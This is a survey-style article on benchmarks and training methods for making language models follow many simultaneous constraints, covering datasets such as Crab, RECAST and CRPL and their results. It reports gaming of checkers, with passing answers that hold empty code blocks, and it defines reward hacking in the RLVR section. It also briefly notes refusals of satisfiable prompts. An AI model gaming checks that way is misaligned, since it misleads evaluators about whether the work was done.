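# Training language models to satisfy many simultaneous constraints

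## What multi-constraint instructions are and how models are scored on them

People often attach requirements to what they ask of a language model, such as a word limit, a format, a required term or a tone. Current models usually meet a single simple requirement but miss more as the list grows. Since about 2023, researchers have measured this decline and tried to reduce it through training. Much of that training uses requirements that a short program can test, such as a word count, because scoring the many answers that training involves then takes little compute. It is less clear whether the skill carries over to requirements that no program can test.

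### One instruction with four constraints

An example of a multi-constraint instruction is "Explain why the sky is blue. Use at most 40 words. Write exactly three sentences. Include the word 'scattering'. Write for a curious six-year-old." The first sentence is the *request*, which states the task. Each of the other four is a *constraint*, a requirement on the answer. The word limit, sentence count and required word are *hard constraints*, which a program can check. Suitability for a six-year-old is a *soft constraint*, which a person or another language model has to judge.

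A model might reply: "Sunlight mixes many colours. Air bounces the blue part around more than the red part. Grown-ups call that bouncing scattering, and it sends blue light to your eyes from every side. Isn't that neat?" This reply is 34 words long and includes "scattering", and most readers would accept its tone. But it has four sentences, so it meets only three of the four constraints.

A *checker* is a short program that decides whether an answer meets a given constraint. For the word limit, it splits the text at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 40. Even this check needs a convention for what counts as a word. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, counts "state-of-the-art" as one word and tells the model so in the prompt. A checker also tests only what its author wrote into it. One of Vasileva's constraints required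 a set number of code blocks, and 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty blocks. Checkers can also reject correct answers. About 27% of the sampled failures on an ordered-list constraint were correct lists in a layout that the checker could not read.

A *judge* is a language model that researchers prompt to decide whether an answer meets a constraint or serves the request well. Researchers usually score soft constraints with a judge, and judges tend to be lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with programs that check hard constraints, treating the programs' results as correct. With five constraints per prompt, the judge rated 81.5% of answers fully compliant, compared with 57.4% for the programs. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%, so the gap nearly doubled, from 24.1 to 44.4 percentage points.

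### Two accuracies

*Per-constraint accuracy* is the share of all constraints that the model meets. *All-constraints accuracy* is the share of prompts on which it meets every one. For m prompts with k constraints each, let s(i,j) equal 1 if answer i meets constraint j and 0 otherwise. Then:

per-constraint accuracy = (1/mk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i,j)

all-constraints accuracy = (1/m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i,j)

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so the answer about the sky scores 0 on the second measure, although it scores 75% on the first. If the model then meets all four constraints on another prompt, its per-constraint accuracy over the two prompts is 87.5% and its all-constraints accuracy is 50%. All-constraints accuracy is the relevant measure for someone whose software rejects any non-compliant answer. Per-constraint accuracy is still useful in research because it shows progress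 on prompts that the model does not yet get fully right.

The names of these measures differ between papers. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, uses "instruction-level accuracy" for per-constraint accuracy and "prompt-level accuracy" for the all-constraints version. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses "instruction-level accuracy" for the all-constraints version. Another benchmark, FollowBench, has a "hard" and a "soft" satisfaction rate, where "hard" refers to satisfying all constraints together and is unrelated to hard constraints. IFEval also has a strict and a loose variant of each score. The loose variant checks the answer again after removing its first or last line and some font markers, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is" does not make an otherwise correct answer fail.

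### Why the combination is harder than its parts

If a model meets each of k constraints independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ.

| Probability of meeting each constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time has less than a 50% chance of satisfying seven at once. Small improvements are therefore valuable. Going from 90% to 95% on each constraint raises the chance of satisfying ten at once from 35% to 60%. To satisfy all ten constraints on 90% of prompts, a model needs a success rate of about 99% on each constraint.

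Real models depart from pᵏ in both directions. Extra constraints can make each constraint harder to meet, so that p falls as k rises. The checker results from Harada and colleagues fit this pattern. Their 57.4% at five constraints corresponds to a p of about 89.5%, which would predict 33% at ten, but the measured rate was 21.3%. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes an important part of such declines to tension between constraints, which rises with their number. For instance, a long list of required words is hard to fit within a tight word limit. Harada and colleagues had screened out conflicting combinations, so the decline in their data probably comes from milder tension or from the number of constraints alone.

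Failures can also cluster in the same answers, which pushes all-constraints accuracy above pᵏ. If the sky example also required the initials of the three sentences to spell "SKY", an answer with four sentences would fail two constraints through one mistake but count as only one failed prompt. With p at 90% and five constraints, all-constraints accuracy is 50% if no two failures share an answer, 59% if failures are independent, and 90% if all five constraints always fail together. In general, it lies between max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) and p.

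### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva measured the decline at each constraint count for 15 models, using a benchmark called the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. It has 36 types of hard constraint and 4,527 prompts, most of which contain one to twelve constraints that can all be satisfied together. A program draws a random set of constraints, fills in their parameters from fixed ranges, discards combinations that no answer could satisfy and shuffles the order. This keeps the difficulty per constraint roughly level as the count changes. The evaluation includes 369,753 individual checks, some of them on a separate group of deliberately impossible prompts.

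Averaged over the models, all-constraints accuracy starts at 70.7% with one constraint, is down to 5.7% at eight and reaches 1.4% at twelve. Per-constraint accuracy falls much more gently and closely follows 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹, so each added constraint costs about 8% of the remaining rate. Vasileva fitted that curve on one to eight constraints, and it predicted nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints the models still met 40.7% of the individual constraints. The count at which all-constraints accuracy first falls below 50% varies a good deal:

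| Constraints | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

As more constraints were added, compliance with constraints on structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words or letters, relative to how well models met each kind in isolation. The constraints that degraded quickly include exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, and rules such as "each sentence must be longer than the last". By contrast, models still avoided a single forbidden word in 87.4% of cases with eight or more constraints. Vasileva argues that models understand the difficult constraints but cannot keep track of them for the length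 of an answer. When the constraint was never to repeat a word, answers earned 78.6% on a scale that gives partial credit, but only 28.4% complied fully. Constraints with a wide gap between partial and full compliance tended to degrade faster, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Vasileva lists avoiding a given letter among the constraints that degrade fastest for this reason, while the paper's own figures show that it retained 95% of its single-constraint rate when there were many constraints.

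Vasileva also tested directly whether constraints fail independently, by computing the correlation between failing one constraint and failing another for 601 pairs. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the two always fail together. The mean was 0.067, and the pairs with notably higher correlations were those that depend on the same feature of the text, such as an exact sentence count and an acrostic (0.50). Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that the rate of satisfying all constraints at once is roughly the product of the success rates for each.

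The power law explains why success collapses as constraints are added, but it predicts the collapse too early. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints at six per prompt. If constraints were independent, it would have got 40% of those prompts fully right, but its threshold of seven means that it got at least half right. For Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints, the formula gives 33%, and the actual figure is also at least 50%. Weak correlations between constraints add up, since five constraints form ten pairs and six form fifteen. Refusals probably contribute too, because a model that declines to answer fails most of its constraints at once, and GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the satisfiable prompts that it failed.

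The thresholds are tentative because they come from a single-author preprint and depend on the output budget. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which reasoning models can use up before they reach the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus got 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three to five in a run with a larger budget. The constraints are also harsher than what most users want. One, for example, requires sentence lengths that form a palindrome.

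How many constraints a model can handle depends heavily on what they are. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave the much older GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and estimated that it could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the individual replacements correctly. This standard scores each replacement separately, so it is easier to meet than Vasileva's, but the rules are also very simple. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a test in which a business report must include up to 500 given words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. On programming tasks, the limit is again low. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the leading models completed fewer than half of the tasks in full compliance when there were three or more constraints, and even the best model completed fewer than 90% when there was only one.

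Vasileva tested three ways to improve results without changing the model, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer gave no consistent benefit. Having the model correct its own output, or counting only the best of five attempts, let models satisfy at most one or two more constraints. Five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because models tended to fail the same prompts again. The remaining option is to train models to satisfy each constraint more reliably.

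### Four terms from training

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, which can come from people or from a stronger model. The training data pair each prompt with an answer that somebody considers good, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For the sky prompt, the data would include a three-sentence reply. Because the data contain only good answers, nothing in them marks a fourth sentence as a mistake.

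*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) supplies that contrast. Each training item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a worse one, for example the three-sentence and the four-sentence reply. He and colleagues, who use it for constraints, write the quantity to minimise as:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(better) / π₀(better)] − β · log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, both answers can become less probable while the loss falls, as He and colleagues warn.

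*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For constraints, the checkers already described do the scoring. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) call this version IF-RLVR and add up a weighted reward for each constraint when a prompt has several. Soft constraints have no checker, so a developer must leave them out or use a judge to score them. The method also risks *reward hacking*, where the model raises its measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a model could earn the full reward for empty code blocks.

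*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses such rewards to update a model. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt (16 in the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues). Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, and 4 of the 16 answers meet them all. The mean is 0.25, so after dividing by the standard deviation, each successful answer scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

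### The recurring benchmarks

Five test sets appear often in this research. The sizes below for IFEval, FollowBench and ComplexBench come from Harada and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Test prompts | Most constraints per prompt | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 3 | checkers |
| IFBench | 300 | 2 | checkers |
| FollowBench | 85 in its mixed set | 5 | mainly a judge |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 14 | a judge, with some rules |
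| MulDimIF | 1,200 | 8 | checkers |

IFEval, the standard test, has 25 types of hard constraint, such as "write more than 400 words". It is now an easy test, and Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as two billion parameters score above 80%. They built IFBench to find out whether high IFEval scores reflect a general skill. It has 58 new constraint types, drawn partly from users' accounts of what they had tried with models. One of them requires the response to contain two statements for every question.

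FollowBench adds one constraint at a time to the same request, over five levels. Its constraints cover content, situation, style, format and imitation of examples, so they include soft ones. However, its mixed set has only 17 prompts per level, and Harada and colleagues point out that models sometimes score better at higher levels than at lower ones. ComplexBench varies how constraints relate to each other, so they may apply side by side, form a sequence of steps, depend on a condition or nest inside one another.

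*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hard constraints into four categories, which are content, format, language and length. It presents them in a list, in running text, or with worked examples that obey the same kinds of constraint. The dataset has 7,906 training prompts in addition to the test prompts. Across 18 models, average accuracy fell from 80.82% at the lowest of four difficulty levels to 36.76% at the highest. The lowest level has one or two constraints from a single category and the highest has four to eight from all four, so the drop reflects more varied constraints as well as more of them.

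## Experiments with example answers and preference pairs for growing constraint sets

SFT and DPO both need prompts with several constraints and answers that obey them, and ordinary training data contains few of either. The easy way to make such data is to have a strong model write and answer constrained prompts, but strong models miss constraints too, and SFT trains the student to reproduce their mistakes. The designs below differ mainly in how they handle these mistakes.

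### Evol-Instruct and Conifer

*WizardLM* (April 2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites a prompt to make it more complex, for example by deepening the question or replacing general concepts with specific ones. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, and a person must still be able to understand and answer the new prompt. Repeating the step makes the prompt gradually harder. "Explain why the sky is blue" might become "Explain why the sky is blue at noon but red at sunset", and the next rewrite might ask for a comparison with Mars.

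Later versions dealt with constraints more directly. *WizardCoder* (2023) applied the method to programming questions and lists five ways to make a question harder, one of which is to add new constraints and requirements in about ten words. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the model writes its own list of methods and a plan before rewriting anything. *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (2024) includes a prompt for adding a single content constraint, such as a subtask, a narrower topic or a required order of steps.

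In April 2024, Sun and colleagues released Conifer, a dataset built around constraints. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 generated Conifer's prompts, constraints and answers. The prompts are graded by difficulty, and training moves from easier to harder ones.

Both datasets now serve mainly as baselines. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same two small models on a range of datasets. On IFEval, models trained on Evol-Instruct or Conifer scored below those trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary conversations between users and a chatbot. Guo and colleagues also argue that rewriting by a language model tends to repeat similar constraints. Newer designs keep an explicit list of the constraints in each prompt so that a checker or judge can test them one at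 a time.

### Correcting a weak model's answers

Before building a dataset, He and colleagues tested whether training on prompts with many constraints works better than training on prompts with few. They split IFEval and FollowBench into training and test prompts, had GPT-3.5-turbo write answers and kept only the answers that met every constraint. They then trained Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-13B-Chat either on prompts that mostly had one constraint or on prompts that mostly had more than three.

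On FollowBench, the many-constraint data raised Vicuna's average all-constraints accuracy from 34.2% to 36.4%, while the single-constraint data lowered it slightly, to 33.6%. The pattern for LLaMA2 was similar. With the many-constraint data, Vicuna improved by more than ten points on prompts with two or three constraints but got worse on prompts with four or five, even though it had trained on prompts with about that many. On IFEval, the two kinds of data produced scores within two points of each other for both models.

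For the main dataset, He and colleagues took 1,467 requests from three public collections and added hard constraints to each, usually three to five, using the constraint types in IFEval. A script removed conflicting combinations. They worded each constraint type in eight ways so that the model would not learn to respond to one fixed phrase.

The answers then go through a correction process:

1. LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the student, answers the prompt.
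2. The IFEval checkers identify the constraints that the answer misses.
3. GPT-3.5-turbo, the teacher, rewrites the answer to fix one missed constraint, then rewrites the result to fix the next, until it has worked through the list.

Suppose the student's explanation of the blue sky is too long and has four sentences instead of three. The teacher first shortens it and then merges two sentences. The final version is the preferred answer in two pairs, one with the original and one with the shortened version. The answers in the second pair differ mainly in sentence count, so that pair targets the sentence-count constraint. An answer with f failures yields f pairs. He et al. train on these pairs with the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on the preferred answer, which keeps that answer from becoming less probable.

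The correction step improved the answers but left many mistakes. LLaMA2's original answers met all constraints on 6.4% of the prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo's direct answers on 21.5%, and the corrected answers, which served as the "preferred" ones, on 35.0%. He and colleagues argue that correction did better than direct answering because it better captures how a small change in the prompt can require a very different answer. But correction also gave the teacher the checkers' results and an extra attempt for every failure, and these might have helped about as much if the teacher had started from its own answers.

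The next table shows all-constraints accuracy on IFEval after each kind of training. The prompts are the same in every trained row.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model as released | 28.8% | 29.9% | 51.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's direct answers | 34.0% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT on corrected answers | 38.8% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| DPO and SFT on the pairs | 42.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

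The two LLaMA2 models gained 14 and 18 points, but Mistral gained only three. Mistral started much closer to the teacher's score of 59.0%, so it probably had less to learn from the teacher's answers. The test uses the same constraint types as the training data, and He and colleagues took some of the constraints' phrasings from the test set.

Only 515 of the 1,467 corrected answers met every constraint, but training on those alone worked about as well as training on the full set. SFT on the 515 brought LLaMA2-13B to 44.6%, compared with 46.2% for the full set and 39.0% for 515 answers picked at random. With preference pairs, the same subset reached 48.6% and the full set 48.2%.

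Gains beyond the practised constraints were uneven. On FollowBench as a whole, LLaMA2-13B's score rose from 42.0% to 42.4% after SFT on corrected answers and to 42.8% after training on pairs. On the 85 mixed prompts, it rose from 25.9% to 38.8% after SFT (11 more prompts) and to 36.5% after training on pairs (9 more). On CELLO, a Chinese benchmark, SFT raised the score from 40.2 to 56.1, while training on pairs raised it only to 44.2. He and colleagues suggest that DPO may generalise less well to prompts unlike those in its pairs.

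### Fitting the constraints to the answer

Qi and colleagues reversed the usual order by starting from a good existing answer and writing down constraints that it already meets, a method they call constraint back-translation. For example, the four-sentence reply about the sky in the previous section failed a prompt that asked for three sentences, but it can be a correct example for a prompt that asks for "between 30 and 50 words" and "a question at the end". The model that makes the data only has to recognise which constraints an answer meets, which is easier than writing an answer that meets many at once.

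The Crab dataset starts from 4,500 prompts and answers in four public datasets, including Evol-Instruct. Every answer has more than 300 words, since a longer answer is likely to meet more constraints by accident. Llama3-70B-Instruct proposes constraints for each answer, guided by 13 example constraint types, then checks them against the answer and drops any that it does not meet. Language models are unreliable at counting, so for six types, including length, a program measures the answer and fills in a template, such as a range that includes the actual word count. A script then picks six to eight constraints at random for each prompt and shuffles them. Half the prompts also include one to three worked examples. The dataset has 13,500 prompts with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

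Crab also comes with an unusual training objective. To ordinary SFT (the forward loss below), Qi and colleagues add "reverse training", in which the model sees the request x and the answer y and has to produce the constraints c:

forward loss = −log P(y | x, c)

reverse loss = −log P(c | x, y)

The first stage uses only the reverse loss on Crab for 70% of training and only the forward loss for the rest. The idea behind the reverse loss is that a model has to understand a constraint to recognise it in a text. ShareGPT conversations are mixed in throughout with ordinary SFT. A second stage applies DPO with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose pairs are not built from constraints.

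The table gives all-constraints accuracy for versions of Mistral-7B. The IFEval column uses the strict variant.

| Training of Mistral-7B | IFEval | FollowBench, average | FollowBench, 5 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.5% | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Developer's own instruction training | 48.6% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Conifer | 45.8% | 44.9% | 30.5% |
| Crab | 47.9% | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Conifer, then DPO | 48.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
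| Crab, then DPO | 49.7% | 49.4% | 31.7% |

Crab's improvement over the base model is weak evidence about constraint following, because the base model had no training in following instructions. Crab improves on the developer's own version only after the DPO stage, which uses no constraint data. Crab scores slightly higher than Conifer on IFEval, but Conifer clearly leads on prompts with five constraints after DPO.

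Qi and colleagues also found that Crab did much worse than Conifer on FollowBench's style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare. Back-translation can only produce constraints for styles that appear in the existing answers, and most of those answers are plain prose. A pipeline that writes the constraint first can include any style. On the mixed prompts, however, Crab did better than Conifer.

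Back-translation may lead to better responses. Qi and colleagues had Llama3-70B-Instruct answer 100 requests with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o gave top marks for qualities such as coherence and engagingness less often when the constraints were present. Crab avoids this drop in quality because its example answers come from models or people who were not working under the added constraints. After both models were trained with DPO, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crab's answers to Conifer's in 60.6% of cases, after a correction for length.

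Removing the reverse objective lowered the average over both benchmarks only from 48.9 to 47.3, and the score on FollowBench prompts with three to five constraints rose slightly. Removing the forward loss on Crab lowered the average even less, to 48.0, so a model that was not trained to answer Crab's prompts did almost as well as one that was. This could mean that learning to recognise constraints teaches a model to follow them, as Qi and colleagues intended, but it could also mean that much of the improvement came from the ShareGPT conversations used to train both versions.

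### More than ten constraints per prompt

RECAST combines back-translation with new answers from strong models, and its prompts are much longer lists. Guo and colleagues start from Tülu 3 Persona IF, an existing set of about 30,000 prompts and answers for training models on constraints. They process each pair in four steps:

1. Programs look for hard constraints that the answer meets, in nine types such as length, keywords and opening word.
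2. A language model proposes soft constraints in ten types, such as tone, style and role, and a filter removes those that the answer does not meet.
3. Four language models each work the selected constraints into the original prompt, and the same four rank the results to choose one.
4. The four models each answer the new prompt and again vote for the best answer, judging accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and conciseness as well as the constraints.

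The resulting dataset, RECAST-30K, has 29,939 prompts with an average of 13.4 constraints each, of which 4.8 have a checker and 8.6 need a judge. Almost four fifths of the prompts have ten or more constraints. Each constraint stays linked to how it is verified, so the data can also provide rewards for reinforcement learning. But the vote in the last step ranks whole answers and does not require the winner to pass every check, so the new answers lose back-translation's guarantee that every constraint is met.

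For testing, Guo and colleagues took 500 prompts with at least 15 constraints and made four versions of each, with 5, 10, 15 and all of the constraints. The table shows all-constraints accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on different datasets, with IFEval (loose variant) for comparison.

| Training data | 5 | 10 | 15 | All | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 10.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 42.7% |
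| ShareGPT | 10.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 46.4% |
| Conifer | 11.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 43.6% |
| Crab | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 42.1% |
| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 73.9% |
| RECAST-30K | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 76.3% |

The Tülu data already provides most of RECAST's advantage over the older datasets. RECAST improves on the Tülu data only at ten constraints and above, where the model still fails at least nine prompts in ten. Results with Qwen2.5-7B are similar. RECAST scores lower than the Tülu data at five constraints (14.5% against 19.5%) and higher at ten (13.0% against 7.0%), and the two score about the same on IFEval.

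The test favours RECAST in two ways. Its prompts come from RECAST-30K, so they share the training data's source and constraint types, and some may have been in the training set. GPT-4o also wrote some of the training answers, voted on all of them and judged the test's soft constraints, which account for much of the measured gain. At 15 constraints, the Llama model trained on RECAST met all the soft constraints on 63.5% of prompts, compared with 55.5% for the one trained on the Tülu data, but scored lower on the hard constraints, at 6.0% compared with 8.0%.

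Guo and colleagues also trained models on only the hard or only the soft constraints. In both cases the model beat the Tülu baseline on the kind it had not trained on, although it did worse than a model trained on both. This suggests that some skill carries over from checkable constraints to others. However, the two kinds overlap, since "format" is one of the three most common types among the constraints that a language model wrote.

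### Whether the training count must match the test count

Guo and colleagues tested whether a model learns to handle only the number of constraints it was trained on. They capped the number of constraints in the RECAST prompts at 5, 10 or 15 and trained a model on each version. They report that each model did best at the test level that matched its cap. The model trained on the uncapped data remained competitive at every level, which suggests that developers can train on a wide range of counts instead of building a separate dataset for each.

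The earlier results of He and colleagues only partly fit this. In their pilot, training on prompts that mostly had more than three constraints helped most with shorter lists. Later, they trained LLaMA2-13B models on prompts with at most five constraints, then tested them on 200 prompts with six or seven. Training with preference pairs helped with these longer lists, raising per-constraint accuracy from 40.2% to 53.1%. But all-constraints accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.3% scored by OpenChat-13B, a general chat model. On new prompts with the usual number of constraints, the trained model reached 19.0%.

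A model can improve on longer lists without a separate skill for handling many constraints, because satisfying each constraint more often helps at any length. The capped runs suggest some additional benefit from training on lists of the target length, but raising the cap also increases the total number of constraints in the training data. Separating these effects would require training sets with the same total number of constraints, spread over more or fewer prompts.

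### Constraints or the teacher's answers

These datasets introduce both constraints in the prompts and answers from a stronger model, and either could raise a student's scores. In He and colleagues' results, the three trained versions of LLaMA2-13B used identical prompts but scored between 41.2% and 48.2%, so the answers and the training method matter a good deal. This comparison can't show how much the constraints contributed to the first 11 points of improvement, because all three versions were trained with them.

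RECAST's ablation comes closer because Guo and colleagues changed the prompts and the answers separately. Their score here is the mean of twelve figures, three for each of the four levels: the share of prompts whose answer meets all soft constraints, the share whose answer meets all hard constraints, and the share whose answer meets all constraints.

| Prompts | Answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
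|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Original | New | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| With added constraints | Original | 18.3 | 13.9 |
| With added constraints | New | 30.5 | 31.3 |

Training on the new answers without the added constraints in the prompts brought no improvement, which counts against the view that students gain simply from copying stronger models. But the teachers wrote those answers to meet requirements that the original prompts do not mention, so the student had no way to connect the answers to the requirements. A fairer control would use the same teachers' answers to the original prompts.

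The sharp drop in the third row is more surprising. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the new prompts and the old answers, but they had derived the constraints from those answers. Errors in the filter may explain the drop. Human reviewers agreed with the filter in 90.1% of the cases they checked, and if 10% of the soft constraints in an average prompt were wrong, only about 40% of the answers would meet all of them. This row is also close to Crab's design, and Crab's data scored 13.8 and 14.0 on the same measure. Qi and colleagues got better results from Crab, but they mixed it with ShareGPT and used reverse training. Guo and colleagues used one SFT setup for all datasets, which presumably left out both.

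*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent ways of making preference pairs. Some have the model correct its own failed answers. Others remove or change a constraint in the prompt so that the model produces an answer that violates the original. The paper's own method, CRPL, changes one hard constraint at a time and controls how the new constraint relates to the old one. For example, it might change "at most 40 words" to "at most 60 words", which allows everything the original did and more, to "30 to 60 words", which overlaps with it, or to "at least 80 words", which excludes it.

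In the overlapping case, a 20-word answer is better than a 50-word one under the original prompt and worse under the changed one. The same text therefore appears as the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. A model cannot lower its loss on such pairs by favouring a writing style, so it has to attend to the constraint.

Li and colleagues compared this with a simpler method in which the preferred answer comes from a teacher, DeepSeek v3.1, and the rejected one from the student. They also ran a version of CRPL in which the student writes all the answers, and reran He and colleagues' preference pairs on current models. The figures are all-constraints accuracy after DPO.

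| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| He and colleagues | 74.1% | 27.6% | 76.9% | 33.7% |
| Teacher's answer over student's | 75.7% | 24.8% | 81.5% | 23.8% |
| CRPL, teacher's answers | 90.7% | 32.0% | 88.0% | 36.4% |
| CRPL, student's answers | 76.9% | 33.3% | 85.8% | 27.6% |

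Training the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own barely helped, even though the same teacher produced the best results in the table. The answers in these pairs differ in who wrote them as well as in how well they follow the constraints, so the student may have learned to imitate the teacher's style more than to follow the constraints. The design of the pairs evidently matters more than access to a strong teacher. The old pairs from He and colleagues lowered Llama's IFEval score but raised its IFBench score by 11 points. This is hard to explain and is a reason to be cautious about single runs.

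The last two rows compare the teacher's answers with the student's own, using the same pair design. On IFEval, Qwen scored 14 points higher with the teacher's answers and Llama scored two points higher. However, CRPL trained on 433 of the 541 IFEval prompts and was tested on the other 108, so the types of constraint were familiar. On IFBench, whose types are new to the models, Qwen scored slightly higher with its own answers than with the teacher's, while Llama scored nearly nine points lower. The version with the student's own answers also collects new ones after each round of training, so the rows differ in more than the source of the answers.

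## Experiments with curricula and rewritten instructions

A model that trains on its own answers needs some of them to succeed. Suppose a model meets each constraint half the time, independently of the others. It then meets all six constraints of a prompt in 1.6% of its answers. If training rewards only answers that meet every constraint, 78% of groups of 16 answers contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups. With two constraints, a quarter of the answers succeed and 1% of the groups contain no success.

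One remedy is a *curriculum*, which starts training with short lists of constraints and moves on to longer ones. Another is to remove from the prompt the constraints that an answer failed, which makes the answer correct for the shortened prompt. Both remedies also change the lengths and number of training prompts, so a gain does not by itself show that the order of training matters.

### Adding one constraint at a time

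In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined a curriculum with DPO, mainly to improve performance on soft constraints. They started from 1,500 requests and added five constraints to each, one at a time. GPT-4o wrote the soft constraints, which concern content, situation or style. The hard constraints came from a fixed list. GPT-4o also answered every version of every prompt.

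GPT-4o may drop an old constraint while handling a new one, so the newest answer is not always the best. For example, if the sky prompt gains the requirement to write for a six-year-old, the new answer might leave out the word "scattering". After each addition, GPT-4o therefore judges the newest answer against the best earlier one under the updated prompt. The winner becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the loser becomes the rejected one. The winner also goes on to the next comparison. This produced 17,043 pairs, spread fairly evenly over one to five constraints.

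The model trained in two stages, first on the pairs with one to three constraints and then on those with four or five. Each stage also included ShareGPT conversations to keep the model from losing earlier skills. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The FollowBench figures are all-constraints accuracy, and the IFEval column averages the strict and loose variants of per-constraint and all-constraints accuracy.

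| Training | FollowBench, 1–3 constraints | FollowBench, 4–5 constraints | FollowBench, average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 44.9% | 51.7% | 74.3% |
| SFT without the judge | 59.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% | 73.8% |
| SFT with the judge | 57.3% | 44.8% | 52.3% | 75.4% |
| DPO without the curriculum | 58.8% | 44.6% | 53.1% | 78.4% |
| DPO with the curriculum | 59.9% | 46.8% | 54.6% | 78.5% |

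The last two rows isolate the effect of order if the run without the curriculum used the same pairs in random order, which the paper does not state outright. The curriculum added 1.5 points on FollowBench and 0.1 on IFEval. DPO without the curriculum produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval and about half the gain on FollowBench. On prompts with four or five constraints, the curriculum added 2.2 points to DPO, while the judge added 6.4 points to SFT.

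Ren and colleagues also tested the model between the two stages. After the first stage, it did better than the original model on prompts with one to three constraints but worse on prompts with four or five. It improved on the longer lists only after training on them. Practice with short lists alone evidently did not prepare the model for long ones, although it may have made the second stage more effective.

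In another run, they replaced the shorter prompts and their preferred answers with the five-constraint versions. This model scored 53.5% on FollowBench, below the full method but slightly above DPO on mixed lengths without the curriculum. It did better than the full method at five constraints (47.6% against 44.6%) and worse at four (42.4% against 48.9%). These opposite results at neighbouring levels have no obvious explanation and are probably mostly noise, so it is hard to rely much on a difference of 1.5 points.

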